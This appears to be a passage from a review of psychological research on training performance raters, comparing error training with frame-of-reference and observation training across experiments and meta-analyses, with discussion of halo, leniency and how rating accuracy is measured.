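The best-known result comes from an experiment Bernardin and Pence published in 1980. They divided 72 psychology undergraduates into three groups. One group received error training, in which the trainer defined the errors, illustrated them with distributions of scores, and led a discussion about which distributions were desirable. Garlinger (1988), in *The Effectiveness of a Rater Training Booklet in Increasing Accuracy*, reports that trainers in such lessons usually showed a sample distribution for each error, then urged trainees to produce something closer to a normal curve and to spread out each person's scores on the different dimensions.

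The second group heard a lecture on the several dimensions of a job and the importance of fair and accurate ratings. These students discussed the dimensions of classroom teaching and came up with examples of good, average and poor behaviour on each. Bernardin and Pence called this rater accuracy training, and later writers treat it as an early method related to frame-of-reference training. The third group had no training.

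All three groups watched a videotape of a classroom instructor and rated the instructor on a scale with behavioural descriptions. Bernardin and Pence had no ratings from before the training, so they compared the groups' distance accuracy only afterwards.

As intended, students who received the error training gave lower average ratings, and their scores on different dimensions correlated less. But their ratings were significantly further from the criterion than those of untrained students, and also further than those of the second group, which did no better than the untrained students. Bernardin and Pence thought the error-trained students had learned a new response set of marking lower and more unevenly.

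Heneman considers the results "highly suspect" because the criterion scores came from a separate sample of undergraduates who were also untrained. The worry is the same as with Borman's managers, but here it could reverse the finding. Suppose the instructor is charming but badly organised and deserves a 4.0 for organisation. Most untrained students let the charm raise their rating, so the criterion sample averages 5.0. The table compares two students from the experiment, one untrained and one whom the course has made more sceptical. The numbers are invented.

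| | Rating for organisation | Gap from the deserved score (4.0) | Gap from the untrained students' average (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 5.2 | 1.2 | .2 |
| Student with error training | 4.4 | .4 | .6 |

The trained student's rating is a third as far from the deserved score as the untrained student's, but Bernardin and Pence's method would record it as three times as far. If the untrained students in the experiment share a bias with those in the criterion sample, the method counts that bias as accuracy.

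This objection holds only if untrained students share a bias. If their ratings differ but are right on average, the mean is a good criterion, probably better than any single expert's rating. Students also watch a lot of teaching, so their consensus about an instructor is more credible than their consensus about a surgeon would be. Nobody can estimate the size of any shared bias from the experiment, because it included no expert ratings for comparison.

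The second training group doesn't rule out the objection. Those students' ratings stayed as close to the criterion as the untrained students' did, so the criterion didn't penalise training as such. But they spent their session telling one another what good and bad teaching looks like, which would strengthen the ordinary student view of teaching that produced the criterion. By the same argument, a criterion based on untrained raters could have hidden a real benefit of their training.

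Bernardin and Pence showed that a lesson on score distributions moved ratings away from those untrained students would have given. The lesson also made ratings less accurate if untrained students were roughly right about this instructor, which seems plausible, at least for the general level of their ratings. A trainer who recommends lower and more spread-out scores without having seen the instructor has no information about that person, so the advice would improve accuracy only if the students had been too generous.

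Heneman also thought the error training was poorly taught, because it was a lecture with no feedback or practice on taped examples. The study therefore tests the effect of telling people which rating distributions look suspicious, and it is weaker evidence about workshops like those Latham designed.

### Recording what happened

Thornton and Zorich, also in 1980, found an advantage for error training. They divided 170 psychology undergraduates into two training groups and a control group, and showed everyone a 45-minute videotape of a leaderless group discussion, an exercise in which several people discuss a problem with no one in charge. The students then answered questions about whether specific events had occurred on the tape, and accuracy was the number of correct answers.

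Before the tape, one training group heard a lecture on observation, which told them to watch carefully, look for details, take notes and pay attention to specific things people said and did. The other group heard the same instructions and a lecture about systematic biases in ratings. The students who heard both were the most accurate, followed by those who heard only the instructions. Both groups did significantly better than the control group.

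Heneman writes that training on errors and observation was more effective than training on errors alone, but the experiment had no group that learned only about errors. It shows the effect of adding a lecture on bias for people who had already been told to take notes and look for details. This effect was positive, although the group that heard both lectures also spent longer preparing for the tape.

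According to Heneman, the answer key again came from untrained undergraduates. This flaw probably biased the study against the training. If most untrained students missed some small event, the key would have been wrong, and a trained student who caught the event would have lost a mark. The trained groups still scored higher.

The students in Thornton and Zorich's experiment, however, did not have to rate anyone's performance. A person can correctly record that a participant interrupted twice without knowing whether that deserves a 3 or a 5 for teamwork. A warning about bias may well make people watch more carefully, but error training like Bernardin and Pence's also tells them what their scores should look like. The students here gave no scores that such advice could distort. The lack of ratings may also be why Stamoulis, who counted three published studies of error training and accuracy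 before 1981, left this one out.

### Resisting planted biases

Fay and Latham (1982) reported the clearest gain in the ratings themselves. They assigned 90 business students to either four hours of the Latham workshop or no training. They also assigned each student one of three rating forms, two based on behaviour and one on traits. Trained students rated more accurately with all three forms.

This experiment used tapes that Latham and his colleagues had made in 1975 of applicants interviewing for jobs as a clerk and a management trainee. The tapes contain passages meant to cause particular errors, such as an opening that gives a strong first impression. To get criterion scores, Fay and Latham cut these passages and had 40 upper-level business students rate the edited tapes. A trained student's accuracy was the distance between their ratings of the full tape and the average rating of the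 edited one, computed for halo, contrast and first-impression errors.

The raters who supplied this criterion were untrained, as in Bernardin and Pence's study, but they had not seen the material that was supposed to mislead people, so their average couldn't contain that bias. The criterion also improves on the workshop's original test, which a group that gave every candidate an 8 would have passed. Here, such a group would do badly if the candidate on the edited tape deserved a 5. The forty students could still have been too generous or missed things in general. Heneman suggests that the best criterion would combine edited tapes with expert raters trained in observation.

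The main reservation is whether the result generalizes. Fay and Latham trained students to resist certain traps and then tested them on tapes containing the same kinds of trap, from the same source as the workshop. In the terms of the earlier algebra, the tapes made the illusory impression large, which left plenty of error for the training to remove. Borman's tapes had no planted distractions. The actors performed at the scripted level on each dimension, so a general impression of a manager was mostly a fair summary of the performance. Both findings can be right, because a warning about first impressions helps when the first impression is misleading.

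A supervisor's general impression of an employee can be misleading because supervisors hear gossip, remember past failures, and have favourites. Raters differ a great deal in their general view of the same person, which suggests that such influences are not rare. Fay and Latham's result suggests that a workshop with practice could help against them, provided that the supervisor can recognise the irrelevant information when it appears. It would help less with an illusory impression that has no obvious source.

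### Comparing the experiments

The five main experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter, so the results need some sorting.

| Experiment | Raters | Error training | What researchers compared the ratings with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borman, 1975 | 90 insurance managers, before and after | Lecture of 5–6 minutes on halo | The same managers' average ratings before the lecture | Halo fell; accuracy rose on two of six dimensions |
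| Borman, 1979 | 123 college students, trained or untrained | About 3 hours of the Latham workshop | Expert ratings of staged tapes | Halo fell, unevenly across two jobs; accuracy did not improve |
| Bernardin and Pence, 1980 | 72 psychology students in three groups | Lecture and discussion on desirable score distributions | Ratings by other untrained students | Halo and average ratings fell; accuracy was worse than without training |
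| Thornton and Zorich, 1980 | 170 psychology students in three groups | Lecture on biases plus instructions on observation | Untrained students' account of what happened on the tape | Trained students recorded more events correctly |
| Fay and Latham, 1982 | 90 business students, trained or untrained | 4 hours of the Latham workshop | Other students' ratings of tapes without the misleading passages | Trained students were more accurate |

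Teaching method doesn't explain the pattern. Heneman was inclined to blame lectures for the failures, but Thornton and Zorich found a gain after a lecture, and Borman found none after three hours of practice and feedback. Course length also seems an unlikely explanation, since three-hour and four-hour versions of much the same workshop gave different results.

What each researcher meant by accuracy is a better guide to these results, a point Heneman also makes about Fay and Latham. The two gains came when the test was close to what the training had covered, which was either noticing events or ignoring information the experimenter had planted. When raters judged ordinary performance on several dimensions, the training made their scores less alike but generally no closer to the criterion. Borman's 1979 experiment provides the strongest evidence on this question because it was the only one of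 the five to combine a control group and expert scores with the ordinary task of rating people at work.

Part of the difference between Borman's result (no improvement) and Bernardin and Pence's (lower accuracy) may come from how they measured accuracy. Borman used correlational accuracy, which does not change when raters become uniformly harsher. Bernardin and Pence used distance accuracy, which uniform harshness can lower, and their course explicitly discouraged high averages.

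These experiments were also small. If Borman's 123 students split evenly, a real improvement of half a standard deviation would have reached significance in about four experiments out of five, but an improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation in only about one out of five. Borman's result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Bernardin and Pence would have had 24 students in each group on an even split, and a simple comparison of two groups that size reaches significance only if they differ by at least about .6 of a standard deviation. Small studies that find a significant difference tend to exaggerate its size, so the real loss of accuracy was probably smaller than the one they observed, even if the criterion was sound.

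Other experiments don't change this conclusion. Zedeck and Cascio (1982) gave undergraduates a lecture on several rating errors, then had them rate supermarket checkers from written descriptions. The lecture didn't improve how well raters distinguished one checker from another, which Heneman describes as necessary for accuracy but not sufficient for it. For example, a rater can separate the checkers clearly but put them in the wrong order.

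Two further tests used people with experience of the work. In Heneman's dissertation experiment, 87 supervisors from a western utility company received error training, a new course on how to observe employees, or, as a control, a general overview of performance appraisal. The results didn't support his prediction that the observation course would beat error training. The difference in accuracy he did find was between rating forms. To his surprise, supervisors rated traits more accurately than behaviours, the reverse of what Fay and Latham had found. Heneman took his results to suggest that raters are already highly motivated to be accurate, which counts against the idea that error training failed in earlier studies because the students didn't care.

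Garlinger tested a training booklet at the US Army's research unit at Fort Leavenworth. The booklet explained common mistakes such as halo, generosity and comparing a person with the one rated before. Twenty-two officers from the Command and General Staff College either read it or solved anagrams, then rated a taped briefing for a battalion operation. Three instructors agreed on a set of criterion ratings. The two groups did not differ significantly in how far their ratings were from these.

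This is a weak test because it included so few officers and because the two groups differed, by chance, in experience. Every officer in the anagram group had served in a battalion before, but only about half of those who read the booklet had. This experience accounted for a significant part of the differences in ratings on one of the two forms. Both groups also agreed closely with the instructors, so there was little room for the booklet to help. Garlinger suggests that the booklet might help less experienced raters more, which is reasonable, but this study didn't test it.

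Some later summaries make the evidence sound more one-sided than it is. Garlinger writes that error training at best leaves accuracy unchanged, which is inconsistent with the results of both Thornton and Zorich and Fay and Latham. Stamoulis writes that accuracy decreased "in certain instances" but cites only Bernardin and Pence, a single experiment with a disputed criterion.

The best additional evidence that error training actually lowers accuracy comes from Hedge and Kavanagh's 1988 study of university supervisors. Stamoulis reports that correlational accuracy decreased among the supervisors who had error training, and that Hedge and Kavanagh concluded the training had harmed accuracy. Marking everybody down by the same amount would not change a correlation, so the trainees must have become worse at telling stronger ratees from weaker ones.

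## Experiments: error training compared with training on the standards

Even if error training is clearly better than no training, it may be a worse use of raters' time than the main alternative, training on the standards. Stamoulis describes how Bernardin and Buckley meant the best-known form of standards training, frame-of-reference training, to work. The organisation first looks for raters whose idea of good work differs from its own. These raters read a job description and discuss what the job requires. They then rate three short descriptions of workers, one outstanding, one average and one unsatisfactory, and write down their reasons. The trainer reveals the correct ratings and the reasons for them, and the group discusses any scores that were off, but not how ratings should be distributed.

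Experimenters who tested this idea usually shortened the course, and they trained every rater instead of only those with unusual standards. Few gave the competing course on errors the same time and practice. Pulakos did in her 1983 thesis, which she published as an article the following year.

### Four groups and one set of tapes

Pulakos randomly assigned 108 students from an introductory course in industrial psychology to four groups of 27. One group took the error training whose script appeared earlier, one took training on the standards, one took a mixture of both, and one had no training. Each type of training lasted about ninety minutes. All the students then rated six of Borman's taped managers on five dimensions, and Pulakos compared their ratings with the experts' mean ratings.

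In the session on the standards, the trainer compared a job to a pie with several slices, handed out the rating scales and explained each dimension. For instance, a manager who is good at structuring the interview states its purpose and keeps control of it, while a poor one lets the subordinate take over. The trainer then described the behaviour that belongs at each level of the scale. The trainees rated the same two practice tapes as the error group and explained their scores to one another, citing specific things the manager had done. The trainer knew the correct scores but used them only to steer the discussion, as in the error training. The two courses were the same length and had much the same format.

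| Average for each group | No training | Error training only | Standards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance accuracy (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.22 | .92 | 1.06 |
| Correlational accuracy, in z units (higher is better) | .82 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| Spread of one manager's scores across dimensions | .95 | 1.30 | .90 | 1.18 |
| Correlation between dimensions, compared with the truth (0 is exact) | .50 | .05 | .40 | .11 |
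| Average rating minus average true score | .27 | .38 | −.01 | −.03 |

The z units come from Fisher's transformation, which spreads out high correlations so that researchers can average and compare them more reliably. The four averages for correlational accuracy correspond to ordinary correlations of about .68, .77, .84 and .77.

Students who learned the standards were the most accurate on both measures. On average, their ratings were .41 of a scale point closer to the true scores than the untrained students' ratings, a difference of about twice the standard deviation between raters within a group. They also stopped being lenient, although nobody had mentioned leniency to them. Students who had heard the lesson on leniency still rated the managers more than a third of a point too high on average, and were no less lenient than untrained students.

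The comparison between the two single courses is the least confounded in the experiment, because practice and time were equal. Training on the standards beat error training by .30 on distance accuracy and .21 on correlational accuracy, both statistically significant differences.

### Halo close to the truth, scores still far from it

Pulakos describes the fourth row of the table in two incompatible ways. In the method section, she subtracts each rater's correlations between dimensions from the true correlations, so a positive number would mean too little halo. In the results section, she treats a positive number as too much halo. The results section is almost certainly right, because raters with higher numbers tended to have less spread across dimensions (the two measures correlated at −.77), and less spread goes with more halo.

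On that reading, the untrained students thought the dimensions were much more closely related than they were. If two dimensions really correlated at .30, for example, an excess of .50 in z units would mean the students' ratings correlated at .67. Error training almost removed this excess on average. An experimenter who knew the true correlations but didn't check whether the scores themselves were accurate would have thought the training was a great success.

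Error training removed 90% of the excess correlation (halo) but only 8% of the distance from the true scores, a change that was not significant. Training on the standards removed 20% of the excess correlation and 31% of the distance. Choosing the course that left less halo would therefore mean choosing the one that produced less accurate raters.

Raters in the error-trained group also varied widely, with a standard deviation of .37 around their average of .05. If their results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of them had correlations below the true ones and so separated the dimensions too much. The same calculation gives about 2% for the untrained group. The course moved many raters past the right amount of halo while others still had too much, and these opposite errors cancelled out in the average.

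### Did error training help or harm?

Error training alone improved one measure of accuracy. Students who took it reached a correlational accuracy of 1.01, significantly higher than the .82 of untrained students. Pulakos concluded that error training may be better than nothing if an organisation wants ratings that vary with the true scores, but may not help if it wants to know each person's actual level of performance.

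Error training may deserve a little more credit than that. Its gain on distance accuracy, .11, was nearly half a standard deviation. With 27 students in each group, even a simple comparison of two groups would detect a gain of that size less than half the time, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the gain was zero. But the untrained students had no task before the test, while the error-trained students had already watched two managers deal with the same subordinate, scored them on the same form and heard how other people scored them. Some or all of their advantage may have come from that practice.

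Pulakos nevertheless writes in the abstract that error training had no effect on accuracy. This refers to the main effect, which averages the effect of error training over students who learned the standards and students who didn't. On the correlational measure, error training raised accuracy by .19 among students who hadn't learned the standards and lowered it by .21 among those who had, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the average.

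Students who covered both rating errors and the standards in one session had significantly lower correlational accuracy than those who spent the whole session on the standards. Their distance accuracy was also worse, by .14, but this difference just misses significance on the strict test that Pulakos used to compare all four groups.

Pulakos suggests two explanations. The combined course covered twice as much information in the same ninety minutes, so students may not have taken it all in. The warnings may instead have shifted their attention from the managers to their own scores, and a few students said they had spread their ratings on purpose.

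Her design can't separate these explanations, as she acknowledges. On both accuracy measures, the combined group scored about halfway between the untrained students and those who learned only the standards. That is roughly what would happen if half as much training on the standards did half as much good and the error training added nothing. A fifth group could have tested this by spending half the session on the standards and half on an unrelated topic. If that group had done as well as the combined group, lack of time could have explained the result without supposing that the warnings did harm.

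An employer with a fixed amount of training time may not care which explanation is right, since either way the time spent on errors would have been better spent on the standards. The answer matters more to an organisation that has already taught its raters the standards and is thinking of adding a warning about halo. If the warning itself does the harm, adding it would be a mistake even if it took no time away from teaching the standards.

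The choice of dimensions also favoured training on the standards. Pulakos planned to use seven, but when she tried out the courses, trainees couldn't take in seven in the time available. She dropped two on which they had particular difficulty telling good from poor performance. She dropped them for every group, but this left the dimensions on which the standards were easier to teach. Even then, training on the standards improved accuracy on only three of the five. It helped with structuring the interview, resolving conflict and developing the subordinate, where the scale described concrete actions such as setting dates to review progress. It didn't help with building rapport or motivating the subordinate, where trainees had to recognise things like a warm and supportive manner.

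The experts who supplied the true scores had studied the same scales, so students who learned the scales were learning to judge as the experts did. Students who learned about errors had to work out the experts' standards for themselves. This advantage is not really unfair, since the course is meant to teach raters the organisation's standard for judging the work. But the gain depends on having such a standard and being able to explain it.

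### Shorter courses and working supervisors

McIntyre, Smith and Hassett published a similar comparison in 1984. According to Stamoulis, some undergraduates had a thirty-minute session on the standards, with a lecture, a discussion of the dimensions and one practice tape with feedback on the correct scores. They were then more accurate than students who had error training and students in a control group. The advantage was larger for distance accuracy than for correlational accuracy.

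In McIntyre and colleagues' study, only the students who learned the standards practised and received feedback, and Stamoulis criticises the study for this. Their advantage over the error group could have come from the practice. The result agrees with Pulakos's but adds less than a second experiment with matched courses would have. Practice may well matter, because Bernardin and Pence's accuracy training, which did no better than no training, included neither practice nor feedback.

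Hedge and Kavanagh's experiment, in which university supervisors lost correlational accuracy after error training, also included two other courses. In a two-day course on observation, supervisors discussed the dimensions and how to watch carefully, rated two practice tapes, received feedback on the target scores and saw videotaped models of good observation. The other course taught decision-making. Both improved correlational accuracy a little, but the gains appeared only when the researchers compared the groups one dimension at a time.

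Again, only the observation group had practice and feedback. Lack of practice may explain why the error-trained supervisors did not improve, but it can't easily explain why they got worse. The observation course is also an imperfect example of training on the standards, because it included some discussion of rating errors and Stamoulis couldn't tell whether the trainers gave examples of good and poor work on each dimension. Supervisors who took it showed more halo afterwards and were slightly more accurate, as Pulakos's students were after learning the standards.

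Hedge and Kavanagh's result is hard to reconcile with the gain in correlational accuracy that Pulakos found for error training. One difference is that her students had practice tapes and group discussion. Another is that Hedge and Kavanagh's university supervisors may have had more accuracy to lose. Someone who has managed people for years may have a sound general impression of who is good, and a warning about general impressions may persuade them not to use it. An undergraduate with no such impression loses little accuracy by ignoring the warning.

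The best evidence that the standards themselves improve accuracy comes from a 1987 follow-up by Athey and McIntyre. Stamoulis reports that they compared training on the standards with information about the dimensions alone and with no training. The full training gave better distance accuracy, and trainees remembered more of what they had learned. Athey and McIntyre credited the gain to the rating standards and the examples of behaviour. Seeing what a 6 for rapport looks like apparently helps raters more than being told that rapport matters.

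### Which parts of accuracy changed

Stamoulis designed his experiment to remove the advantages that earlier researchers had given to training on the standards. He divided 129 undergraduates at Virginia Tech among error training, training on the standards and a control course. Each course had the same parts in the same order: a general lecture on appraisal, a discussion of the dimensions, six example tapes, three practice tapes and feedback. The control course covered job satisfaction instead of errors or standards. Everyone rated three taped performances by a job interviewer before the course and three more after it.

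His error training was blunter than Pulakos's. The trainer showed the group sets of ratings such as a row of almost identical 4s and explained that these were halo errors. The trainer told students to avoid halo by giving every person some high and some low scores, and to avoid leniency by giving lower ratings. The feedback on the practice tapes covered how well each student had avoided the two errors, and the trainer never revealed the correct scores. The students did learn about rating errors, averaging 8.3 out of 10 on a test of the subject, compared with 4.1 for the others.

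Stamoulis used Cronbach's four components instead of the correlation that Borman and Pulakos had used, because a correlation doesn't measure how far ratings are from the target scores. In the table below, lower numbers mean less error after the course.

| Component | What it measures | Error training | Standards | Control course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | The overall level of the ratings | .41 | .57 | .63 |
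| Differential elevation | Which ratees are better overall | No significant difference from the others | .45 | .63 |
| Stereotype accuracy | Which dimensions the group does well on | .71 | .46 | .63 |
| Differential accuracy | Which ratee is strong on which dimension | .71 | .50 | .56 |

Students who took error training did best on elevation, ending up with an average rating closer to the true average than either of the other groups. Stamoulis had predicted this, reasoning that most raters are too generous and that advice to mark lower would usually move them in the right direction. The drop in these students' error, from .53 to .41, was not significant, and part of their lead arose because error rose from .39 to .57 among students who learned the standards. But the lead remained significant after Stamoulis adjusted for differences between the groups before the course.

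Students given error training did significantly worse on differential accuracy than the control group, who had only practised and talked about job satisfaction. The advice on halo would be expected to reduce this kind of accuracy in particular. A rater who must give each person some high and some low scores has to decide which dimensions get which, and the course doesn't help with that decision. If the rater hasn't noticed a real difference, they will partly invent the pattern of highs and lows. The error training group also had the highest error on stereotype accuracy, though there the significant difference was from the standards group.

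Differential elevation concerns how well raters tell ratees apart. In this experiment, students who learned the standards were significantly better on this component than the control group, while Stamoulis reports no significant gain for those who learned about errors. That makes sense, because the trainer told the error group to spread out each person's scores across the dimensions and to lower everyone's scores, and a rater can do both without separating the best interviewer from the worst.

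Stamoulis used the average ratings of 193 other undergraduates from the same pool as target scores, and the trainer of the standards group taught students to match those averages. He defends this choice by arguing that a standard always belongs to a particular setting and that a large sample gives a stable average. But the students in the standards group were learning the criterion for their own test. Like Bernardin and Pence's criterion, it also includes any bias that undergraduates share, so a student who resisted such a bias would have seemed less accurate. Shared bias can't fully explain the control group's advantage on differential accuracy unless it was common in ratings of the tapes, but it could have made the gap larger.

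Stamoulis also expected error training to harm raters who already had sound standards, because they had something to lose, and to make little difference to raters whose standards were idiosyncratic. He classified the students by comparing their answers to 100 items from a personality questionnaire with the average answers of a larger sample. His hypothesis might explain why some experiments find harm and others don't, but his experiment couldn't test it properly. Before the course, the students with supposedly idiosyncratic standards were no less accurate than the others, and they were more accurate on one component. When the control students took the questionnaire again, fewer than half kept their original classification.

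### Training raters to separate ratees by the right amount

Stamoulis and Hauenstein (1993), in *Rater Training and Rating Accuracy*, compared the same two kinds of rater again and included a control course with the same structure as the others. Their subtitle contrasts training for "dimensional accuracy" with training for "ratee differentiation", which suggests a more favorable view of the purpose of error training. On this view, raters who bunch their scores may benefit from encouragement to spread them, as long as they do so between people who really differ.

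Cronbach's formula for differential elevation shows when this can work. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the rater's average score for each ratee, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true averages, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two sets of averages. The squared error is

$$s^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho s\sigma$$

This is smallest when $s = \rho\sigma$. A rater whose judgments are imperfect should therefore spread the ratees out less than they really differ. Suppose that the true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the rater's judgments correlate with them at .7:

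| Spread of the rater's averages | Squared error |
|---|---|
| .50 | 1.45 |
| 1.05 (the best value) | 1.15 |
| 1.50 (the same as the true spread) | 1.35 |
| 2.00 | 2.05 |

A rater who bunches everyone together can become more accurate by using more of the scale, which is the best theoretical case for advising raters to spread their scores. Accuracy improves only up to a spread of 1.05, and a rater who goes on to 2.00 ends up less accurate than at the start. To know where to stop, the rater needs to know how much the ratees differ and how good their own judgment is. Improving that judgment helps more than adjusting the spread. If the correlation rose from .7 to .85 and the spread stayed at 1.05, the squared error would fall from 1.15 to about .68.

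Rater variability training was an attempt to keep the useful part of the advice. It aims to make the variation in a rater's scores match real differences in performance. A trainer would show raters several ratees of different quality and help them judge how far apart the scores should be, rather than telling them to avoid a row of 4s.

Hauenstein, Facteau and Schmidt tested it in 1999 and found no clear difference between its results and those of frame-of-reference training. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a Virginia Tech thesis from 2000, was another attempt to distinguish the two. It used performances that differed in subtler ways, varied the purpose of the ratings, calculated Cronbach's components by alternative methods, and added a control group that received numerical feedback on its accuracy but no lecture.

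It is not surprising that variability training overlaps with training on the standards. To learn how far apart two employees should be on a scale, a rater has to learn what work at different points on the scale looks like, and training on the standards already teaches this. Like error training, variability training deals with how widely scores vary, but most of its useful content may come from the standards.

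Training on the standards has since become the usual recommendation. *Beyond rating accuracy*, a paper on assessment centres, where trained assessors score job candidates in simulated tasks, calls it an effective way to improve accuracy but adds that less is known about the influence of the trainer, the setting and the training materials. The size of its advantage over no training is also less certain than past studies suggest. Hauenstein and McCusker (2017) argue in *Rater training* that those studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it too easy to show an improvement. In their experiment, repeated practice in making ratings improved accuracy compared with a carefully designed control group.

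Pulakos's untrained students had no practice, so practice probably explains part of the .41 gap between them and the students who learned the standards. It can't explain the .30 gap between the standards group and the error group, because both groups practised on the same two tapes.

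## Pooled and correlational evidence on errors and accuracy

Most of the experiments so far tested one course on fewer than 150 raters, and their results differ. Two other approaches use more raters or more studies. The first checks whether raters who show less halo or leniency also rate more accurately, as the designers of error training assumed, and it gives that assumption almost no support. The second, meta-analysis, averages the results of many training experiments. It nevertheless suggests that error training improves accuracy on average, contrary to the common claim that it lowers accuracy.

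### Do raters with fewer errors rate more accurately?

Borman (1977) had accuracy scores and error indices for the same 146 student raters, so he could test directly whether rater errors make ratings inaccurate. If they did, the two measures should have been strongly correlated, always in the same direction. The correlations ran from about −.12 to .18. With 146 raters, chance alone often produces correlations of up to .16 in either direction, so nearly all of that range could be noise. Even a real correlation of .18 would mean that the error index accounted for only about 3% of the differences in accuracy.

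In a 1981 review of halo, Cooper estimated that halo and accuracy share a median of 8% of their variance, a correlation of about .28, and that raters who showed more halo tended to be more accurate. Pulakos called this relationship a paradox because psychometric theory holds that error produces inaccuracy. But the halo index also picks up true halo, and the relationship is a paradox only if the index measures error.

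The 8% figure is probably a little too high. Shared variance is a squared correlation, so it can't be negative, and small studies produce some of it by chance. In a study of 30 raters whose halo and accuracy were unrelated, it would still average about 3%. But chance doesn't explain why the relationship tended to go in one direction.

In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) pooled ten studies with a combined sample of 1,096 and correlated measures of halo, leniency and range restriction with Cronbach's four components of accuracy. The average correlation was .05.

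Two statistical artifacts can produce an average that low. Unreliable measurement weakens any observed correlation. For instance, if the error index and the accuracy score each had a reliability of .5, a true correlation of .10 would show up as .05. The raters in a study may also differ from one another less than raters in general do, which weakens the correlation too. (Statisticians also call this range restriction, but here the term refers to the sample of raters, not to a pattern in anyone's scores.) Murphy and Balzer corrected for both problems. The 90th percentile of the corrected correlations averaged .11, so even the most favourable tenth of correlations typically started at a level where the index explains about 1% of the variance in accuracy.

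Suppose an organisation has 200 raters and keeps the 100 with the least halo, hoping to keep the accurate ones. The table shows how many of those 100 would be in the more accurate half of the 200, if low halo goes with accuracy and both are normally distributed.

| Correlation between the index and accuracy | Raters from the more accurate half, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| .05 (Murphy and Balzer's average) | 52 |
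| .11 (their average 90th percentile) | 54 |
| .18 (the largest in Borman's study) | 56 |
| .79 (between Pulakos's two accuracy measures, ignoring the sign) | 79 |

Tossing a coin for each rater would do almost as well as measuring their halo.

The average of .05 covers many pairings of error and accuracy measures, so it could hide a useful correlation in one of them. Leniency, for example, ought to be related to elevation, because both concern the overall level of the ratings, but there is less reason to expect it to be related to differential accuracy. Murphy and Balzer considered whether error measures might be valid in some circumstances and concluded that the data were not consistent with this. They also found no moderators (features of the studies that made the relationship stronger or weaker), but a search across only ten studies could easily miss one.

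The choice of accuracy measure may also explain part of the gap between .05 and Cooper's estimate. A rater who relies on an accurate general impression of each ratee will show strong halo and also score well on correlational accuracy, but among Cronbach's components the impression mainly improves differential elevation.

### Why halo can be harmful and still not predict accuracy

Murphy and Balzer's result shows that halo cannot stand in for accuracy, but it does not show that halo is harmless. Here are four imaginary raters, described with the algebra from the theory section. They differ in their illusory impressions (var h) and in their noise (var e). As before, the general and specific parts of the true scores each have a variance of .5.

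| Rater | var h | var e | Correlation between dimensions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | .1 | .1 | .50 | .2 |
| L | .1 | .5 | .38 | .6 |
| M | .5 | .1 | .63 | .6 |
| N | .5 | .5 | .50 | 1.0 |

Across these four raters, the correlation between measured halo and squared error is exactly zero. K and N show the same halo, although N's squared error is five times K's. L and M have the same squared error, but one shows much more halo than the other.

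The illusory impression still makes each rater less accurate. Without it, M's squared error would fall from .6 to .1 and N's from 1.0 to .5. The index doesn't reflect this because noise also makes ratings less accurate but *lowers* measured halo, and in this group the two effects cancel out. Raters with more halo would be less accurate if raters differed mainly in their illusory impressions, but more accurate (the direction Cooper reported) if they differed mainly in noise. A mixture of the two should produce an average correlation close to zero.

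A correlation between halo and accuracy across raters also can't predict how training raters to reduce halo will affect their accuracy. Suppose that the untrained raters who give uneven scores tend to be those who watched most closely. Low halo would then go with accuracy, but telling inattentive raters to give uneven scores would not make them watch more closely. Their scores would only resemble those of attentive raters, and halo would lose whatever value it had as an index of accuracy. Conversely, a course that made raters watch more carefully could improve accuracy without changing halo.

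Halo can make ratings more useful for some purposes. Employers often check a selection test by correlating its scores with later performance ratings, and Nathan and Tippins reported in 1990 that these correlations can be higher for ability tests when the ratings show more halo. One explanation is that ability tests mostly predict how well people perform overall, and ratings that rely on a general impression contain more of that information. But the correlation can also rise because something irrelevant to the job affects both the test scores and the impression. For example, articulate people may do better on the test and also charm their supervisors, even if the job doesn't require them to be articulate.

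Examination boards face a related problem when they correct for rater errors afterwards. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, discusses statistical methods that estimate how harsh each essay marker is and adjust the marks accordingly. A marker who is half a point too harsh on average may have marked a particular essay correctly, and adding half a point then makes that mark wrong. He prefers to use the estimates to choose essays for experts to reread, especially those near a pass mark. This is a sensible use of an imperfect index, because an expert can then look at the essay itself. Comparing markers who scored the same work also helps separate harsh markers from weak essays, which simple indices of leniency can't do.

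### What error training does on average

Murphy and Balzer's evidence undermines the original reason for error training, but the training could still work for another reason. For example, warnings about first impressions might make raters more careful. Researchers need to pool the training experiments to find out whether the training works.

Meta-analysts usually put experiments with different rating scales on a common footing by computing a standardised difference for each one:

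$$d = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{A}_{\text{untrained}}}{SD}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average accuracy of a group and $SD$ is the standard deviation between raters within a group. In Pulakos's experiment, error training improved distance accuracy by nearly half a standard deviation, which would be a $d$ of just under .5. The meta-analyst averages the $d$ values, normally giving larger studies more weight.

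Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled 29 studies, mostly of job performance ratings. They sorted the training into four types and examined its effects on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observational accuracy (how well raters notice and remember what happened).

| Type of training | What raters learn | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| Error training | Common rating errors and how to avoid them | Rating accuracy improved |
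| Performance dimension training | What the dimensions are, by helping to write the scale or studying it beforehand | Halo fell moderately; accuracy improved modestly |
| Frame-of-reference training | What poor, average and good work looks like, with practice and feedback | The largest gain in rating accuracy |
| Behavioural observation training | How to watch and record behaviour, for example in a diary | Observational accuracy improved, and so did rating accuracy |

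Woehr and Huffcutt pooled the available experiments and found that raters who had error training were more accurate than raters who had not. The result surprised them, since the accepted view by then was that error training did nothing for accuracy or harmed it, and it is the main reason to qualify that view. But training on the standards still improved accuracy more than error training did, as in Pulakos's experiment, so an employer choosing between the two would choose training on the standards.

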